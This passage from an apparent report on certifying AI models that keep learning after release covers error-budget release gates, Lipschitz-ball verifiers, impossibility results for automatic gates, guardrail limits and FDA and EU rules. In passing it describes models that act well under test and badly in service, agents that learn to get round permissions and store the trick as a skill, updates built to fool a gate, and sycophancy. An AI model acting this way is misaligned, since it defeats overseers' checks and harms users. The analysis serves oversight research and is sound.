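The ceiling of 87 is calculated as if every proposed update were safe, while the risk budget is calculated as if every one were unsafe. If a share π of the updates is unsafe, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is π times the sum of the false acceptance rates. If one update in 1,000 is unsafe, a developer that tolerates one unsafe acceptance in a million updates can allow a false acceptance rate of 0.1% for each update. The ceiling then rises from 87 to about 18,300. The higher ceiling still doesn't allow an endless series, because the false acceptance rates must have a finite total if π never falls below some fixed level above zero.

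The separation matters even more. At a separation of 5, the same formula allows about 600,000 acceptances, more than the verifier in the table. Running 25 times as many test cases would raise the separation from 1 to 5 if the overlap comes only from random variation in scores, but more tests of the same kind won't help if it comes from a fault that they never trigger.

A fixed suite has an error rate that no passing threshold can remove. Suppose an unsafe update gets a perfect score with probability q. Any gate that accepts perfect scores will then accept each unsafe update with probability at least q, so the total risk keeps growing as updates continue. Over a limited period, the risk may still be very small. If q is 0.1% and 1% of updates are unsafe, Composer's schedule of about 1,752 updates a year would let through an unsafe update with a perfect score roughly once every 57 years.

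The gate can continue for longer if the amount of evidence grows. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a revision of the error-budget paper from the previous section, test each candidate against the current model on fresh cases. They limit the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement to a chosen level. For a true improvement of μ and a 90% chance of detecting it, enough cases for the kth test are

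n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln 10)²

where αₖ is that test's share of the error budget. If the budget is 5%, αₖ is 0.05/(k(k + 1)) and the improvement is one percentage point, this gives about 236,000 cases for the first test and 995,000 for the millionth. So the cost grows slowly, though it starts high. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of acceptances over all time is finite. This agrees with the main point of Scrivens's theorem, and it closes the exception for slow schedules.

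They tried the procedure on two updates to an image classifier. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws, and the gate accepted it. The second looked 0.43 points better on the development images but was 0.02 points worse on new confirmation draws, so the gate kept the earlier model. Both confirmation tests drew at random from one fixed pool of images. A developer could do the same with a large hidden suite, but the guarantee would cover only accuracy on that suite. Two decisions are also little evidence of the error rate over a long series.

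### The Lipschitz ball verifier

Scrivens offers a way round the theorem for systems that can prove a property over a region of weights. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast something can change. If the weights move by a distance d, the behaviour of interest changes by at most L × d. The verifier works as follows:

1. Check that the starting weights θ₀ are safe in a stated set of situations.
2. Measure the margin m, the smallest amount by which they are safe.
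3. Calculate the radius r = m/L.
4. Accept an update if its weights are less than r from θ₀.

If L is correct, the behaviour of any accepted version changes by less than L × r = m, the full margin, so the false acceptance rate is zero. As with the locally invariant domains described earlier, this holds for every update inside the ball, however the update was produced.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compares the ball with 18 classifiers on a 240-weight neural controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed the two conditions. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still had false acceptance rates that summed to 52 over the run, while its true positive rates summed to 66.

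This is weak evidence about regression suites. Nearly all of these classifiers used only the controller's weights or 13 summary figures, without running the controller. Three other gates ran the full simulation on each candidate, and two of them accepted no unsafe updates while still accepting 37 and 78 safe ones. That simulation also defined which updates counted as safe, so their perfect result shows only that the classifiers failed because they didn't run the tests.

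The ball accepted all 500 updates without an error, but those updates were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers. It accepted no updates of that larger size. Counting acceptances also exaggerates the benefit, because all 500 versions stayed very close to the first. A separate search for better controllers inside one ball had improved performance by 2.95% by the time it had used 95% of the radius.

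To go further, Scrivens checks the new weights and builds another ball around them, a method called ball chaining. On a simulated robot arm, a chain of ten balls raised the average reward by 4.31 points with no false acceptances. After obstacles were added, four of five runs still had no false acceptances, but the fifth accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks, probably because L was estimated from sampled changes. Scrivens also calculated proven values of L for controllers with up to 17,408 weights, but at that size the proven radius was more than 700 times smaller than the estimated one.

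### Ball verifiers on language models

In the GPT-2 test, Scrivens trained an adapter with 147,456 weights on a model with 124 million, using 30 steps on Wikipedia text. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed under a limit of twice the trained model's 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball stayed under the limit, as did 92 of 100 outside it. The estimated true positive rate was 35%.

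Scrivens capped the radius of this ball at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's weight vector. The margin of 16.31 and the estimated L of 0.168 would otherwise have given a radius of about 97. The eight failures occurred at more than 1.5 times the capped radius. If any of them was less than 97 from the starting weights, the estimate of L was too low. Random changes are also a less demanding test than real training, which is more likely to move the weights in the few sensitive directions described earlier.

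Perplexity is also a poor measure of safety, because a model that predicts Wikipedia well would pass even if it helped with malware. A verifier proves only the property someone has written down, and nobody has a definition of refusal or honesty that software can check for every request.

Scrivens then fine-tuned an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps, using ball chaining. Of these steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 required a check with ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and was still failing at the end.

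The verifier here depended on a fixed regression suite. Each new ball started from a model that had passed only ten prompts, and passing ten can't rule out a failure rate of 25% on similar prompts. In the 50-prompt run, the 151 steps inside a ball weren't checked individually, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have failed. Balls with a calculated L would be much smaller. By Scrivens's formula, each would hold about two training steps for a model of this size.

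### Updates that react to the gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, reach an impossibility result without any statistics. They treat the current agent as a program p, the proposed update as a program q and the gate as a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. Now let q do the following:

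1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, it has accepted an update that isn't an improvement, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. So no automatic gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else across all possible updates. A computer-checked proof accompanies the paper.

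The result also covers a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because the proposals can be written to behave differently depending on which one it picks. It also covers a randomized gate that must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, since a deterministic program could simulate all the coin flips and take the majority answer. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but it still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

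Either half of the guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful gate accepts an update only if there is a proof that it is an improvement, but it will miss infinitely many improvements that have no such proof.

A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the score counts only what a program does in its first T steps, and the gate runs each of a fixed number of proposals for T steps. Running the whole gate takes more than T steps, so a candidate that has to run it first can't finish in time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues prove that this gate finds an improvement in the time-limited score whenever the proposals include one.

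But the limited score can rise while the true score falls. They construct a series of programs that do some tasks quickly, some too slowly for the test to count, and some wrongly. Here it is for ten tasks:

| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
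| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Unlike bio-creep, this decline would get past a gate that compares every version with the original, because each version's measured score is higher than the original's. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which is another reason for a developer to keep a slow suite alongside the fast one.

### How far ordinary learning resembles this

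A language model's updates don't normally contain the gate's code, and an update trained on accepted code suggestions has no way to respond to the verdict. The developer can also limit the length of each answer, so the model always stops. There is no reason to expect training to accidentally produce a candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted.

Weaker forms of dependence are more realistic. A model reaches users only after the gate has accepted it, so a model that can tell a test from real use has, in effect, information about the verdict. If it behaves well in tests and badly in service, the gate will wrongly accept it. The models described in earlier sections often recognise tests, but a model can recognise a test without exploiting it.

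The update process can also depend on the test suite even when the model itself doesn't. If a developer keeps adjusting a rejected update until it passes, the suite has influenced the result. In their survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that even an evaluator that never changes can distort which updates survive. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks but overlooks broken permissions may repeatedly favour agents that get round permissions. An agent might then store such a workaround as a reusable skill and pass it on to later versions. Gong, Bi and colleagues also caution that experiments in which models behave differently under perceived oversight do not establish that this effect grows over a series of updates.

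The series of rising scores can occur without such awareness. Composer came close to an example when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. So for ordinary learning, the table above seems a more realistic warning than the self-referring program.

### Finite guardrails and hostile prompts

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents another impossibility result, applying Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised the result in *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model* (2026), which concludes that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

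The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some of them. Suppose a checker could confirm one such case. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that case, and output the prompt. It needs little more than the digits of n, so for large n it is shorter than n, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

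The checker therefore can't confirm a fact about the length of programs, which is different from whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will always get through, but that doesn't follow from the proof. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would stop all attacks, so the claim can only apply to guardrails that also let ordinary requests through. Practical evidence supports the claim better. Language offers endless ways to disguise a request, and Vassilev cites recent attacks on AI agents that succeeded almost every time.

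The result also doesn't involve updates, since it concerns hostile prompts sent to one system, which could be completely frozen. Its relevance to regression suites is that refusing every known attack doesn't show that no other attack will work. Continued learning doesn't cause this problem or make the theorem stronger.

NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Because the guardrails would then keep changing, a developer would need to check that each new rule hasn't weakened an old one or blocked ordinary requests.

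### What a certificate can still cover

A developer can't truthfully promise that a pass on a fixed suite will hold for all later versions, whatever the updates do. Nor can it promise that an automatic gate will accept every improvement and nothing harmful for ever. It can still make claims with stated limits:

| Claim | What limits it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every version in this region keeps this property | The property and the region | A proof, including a valid L if the region is a ball |
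| Measured failure rates are accurate for every version that learning can reach | The updates | A small set of reachable models and stable traffic |
| The gate is unlikely to accept an unsafe update this month | Time | Limits on the false acceptance rate and on how many updates are unsafe |

The last claim is the most practical for a large language model. To estimate the false acceptance rate, the developer can deliberately make unsafe versions and submit them to the gate. If the gate rejects all 300, the rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Composer's schedule would produce about 146 updates a month. If at most 1% of those are unsafe, the chance of accepting an unsafe update in a month is at most 146 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.5%. Over a year, this upper bound rises to about 18%.

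These figures hold only if the planted faults resemble the ones that learning produces. A model trained to write malware is easy to make and catch, but a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would have passed a gate that had no test for it. The developer would have to add each newly discovered kind of fault to the planted set and re-estimate the rate.

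## How do regulators treat models that learn after approval?

A regulator can approve a plan for future updates instead of reviewing every update. The developer writes down what may change, how it will test each new version and which results count as a pass. If the regulator accepts the plan, the developer can release any version that follows it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule. For general-purpose models, the law mostly lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new evaluation.

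### FDA's change plans

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The recommended contents are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA (2025) reissued under the same title. A plan has three parts:

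- Description of modifications: each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should reach.
- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the effect of making them all.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detects 90% of cases and the margin is two points, the manufacturer must show that every later version detects at least 88%. This prevents bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive updates. FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the most recent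 one, which helps protect improvements made since the original.

FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the model's developers, and how it will avoid bias if it reuses that data. If a version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. The impact assessment has to consider all the changes together, which is sensible because updates that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

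FDA recommends that a plan cover only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. In one version of the hospital example, retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to claim this ability, because the plan included no tests for it. In another example, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a planned change to ventilator software because it can't use the agreed standard for judging correct answers.

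### Updates that no person releases

FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA will consider plans that include these updates and suggests that manufacturers limit what they may do. The manufacturer should state how often updates will happen and whether every device will get the same ones. If versions will differ between hospitals or patients, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify the difference. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same points about automation, frequency and local changes in its account of the guidance's August 2025 version.

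It is hard to find a device that has used this route. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance updates its own model, and there seems to be no published count of authorised devices that learn without a person releasing each version. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) covers the clearance of GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, but its headline is weak evidence that the software changes itself. The article describes regulators as letting medical AI evolve without restarting the approval process, which any change plan allows, even if people test and release every version.

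A coding model like Composer could meet some of FDA's conditions, since Cursor's loop already ran a suite before each release. Describing the changes in advance would be much harder, because a developer can't list everything a model might learn from its users. For example, nobody planned for Composer to put off risky edits by asking questions. A plan could instead list what must stay the same, such as the refusal rate on malware requests, and let the rest change, but it would protect only the behaviours on the list.

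### Less proof before release, more monitoring after it

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a different approach for generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and doesn't change policy. One of its questions is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat its benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

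Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains why the existing quality rules may not be enough. After release, they require new verification when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative system's performance can drift without any distinct change. Lenz also points out that pass marks should come from a device's design requirements, but FDA's discussion paper doesn't cover how to write those requirements for a system with varied outputs and continuous adjustments.

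The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), strongly supports relying more on monitoring. It argues that a study before release covers only one version and one test population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device makers, so it has an interest in cheaper approval, but its argument is sound for faults that appear only in use or after later updates. The argument is much weaker for faults that an earlier study would have found, because monitoring finds those only after patients have been exposed to them. Lenz says FDA has previously suggested accepting less study before release in exchange for more monitoring, but has been reluctant to do it.

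A device maker may not control the updates if its product uses another company's model. According to Covington, FDA asks which contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such changes. In 2024, Innolitics suggested that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night. It now advises them to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. A fixed version is the stronger protection because a nightly test could let a faulty model run for a day and would miss any change it doesn't measure.

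Manufacturers can also limit what the language model controls. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Updating the language model in such a product might cause it to misinterpret a patient's answer, but can't change the protocol.

FDA received conflicting advice in more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lenient could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. For more than a year, FDA has been looking for an answer to what should trigger a reassessment, a question it asked in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

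### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change to its intended purpose or a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan in the first assessment.

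Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This is close to the FDA's approach, but for many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan.

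The effect on a model with many small updates depends on how precisely the provider must describe them. If the provider only has to set a permitted range of performance, one assessment could cover thousands of updates. If the provider must list each change, a model that learns from open-ended use would soon change in ways its documentation does not cover.

Article 15 also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. Suppose a recruitment system ranks applicants and learns from who gets hired. Employers mostly interview the people it ranks highly, so most hires come from that group and seem to confirm the rankings, even if the rankings are biased. Rerunning an old test set might miss the bias if the test set shares it. The provider could check by having employers interview a small random sample of all applicants.

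These rules have not yet been tested in practice. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### When does a general-purpose model need a new evaluation?

Goemans and colleagues observe that much regulation of the most capable models focuses on developers' decisions to build and deploy a model. This focus works well when a developer makes a few such decisions a year, but Composer's schedule could produce 34 a week.

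| Rules | What calls for new work | Fit with many small updates |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer has reason to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds; its most capable models also generally need an updated report every six months | Fairly good, if monitoring detects the change |
| California's SB 53 | The developer deploys a new model or a substantially modified version | Depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison |
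| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely follows California's approach | Probably the same weakness |

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Its main trigger can apply to gradual change because it concerns the current risk, regardless of the size of the last update. But the developer has to notice that the risk has changed. The six-month report is a fallback, but a model that changes every five hours could go through about 876 versions between reports.

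Under SB 53, developers that deploy a substantially modified model must publish a report that includes a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, it might never reach its own threshold, even after the model has changed a lot. Comparing each version with the last one it reported on would solve this.

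The laws also use computing power to decide which models to cover. Wilf-Townsend warns that this becomes less reliable if models gain abilities through use. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so small updates add to the total. But computing power is a poor guide to changes in safety, since Guo, Chen and colleagues undid most of one model's refusals with just 25 weight updates.

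### Approvals that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluators state how long their results should remain valid and what should trigger a new evaluation. A calendar date alone would be a crude limit, since a model that changes every five hours goes through 144 versions in 30 days, while a frozen model stays the same.

The developer could instead calculate the period between full reviews from the release gate's error rate. In the example at the end of the previous section, each update had at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe and still passing. The chance that at least one such update gets through could reach 5% after about 513 updates, or 107 days. A regulator that trusted the estimate and accepted that risk could require a full review every three and a half months.

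The Initiative also suggests drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation once a model differs from the tested version by a set amount. Many small updates would eventually add up to that limit, if the developer always measures from the same version. The main objection is that there is no agreed measure of drift, and an average over all traffic can hide rare failures. A workable rule would have to specify the behaviour, the test requests and the permitted loss, and the regulator would need to keep some of the requests secret.

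Update logs would record what the model learned after release, so that investigators could trace a harmful change to its source. If the developer also keeps every checkpoint, storage becomes a significant expense. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year would require about 1.75 petabytes. Privacy is a harder problem, because a full log of what a model learned from conversations would include those conversations. A developer could keep only the test results and training settings for each update. Investigators could then find out when a fault began, but often couldn't tell which data caused it.

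Another proposal is to separate the parts of a model that keep it safe from the parts that learn. This is easy when safety comes from a fixed protocol outside the model, but much harder inside a neural network, where safety and learning depend on the same weights.

Under continuous certification, regulators would see a model's behaviour in real time, and auditors would have continuing access to its training data, update process and current weights. The cost would depend partly on where the models run. If one company hosts every user's version, an auditor can sample them there, but if the versions run on people's own computers, the auditor needs access to those machines. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual versions could raise serious privacy concerns.

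Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow models to change, which could reduce the need to watch individual users but could also block useful learning. Such controls would help with a problem of responsibility that he illustrates with an insurance agent. A developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate, another company adapts it for insurers, and the agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and probably has no way to test for it. The developer has the expertise to run such tests, and could try the update procedure on simulated insurance agents before letting real ones use it.
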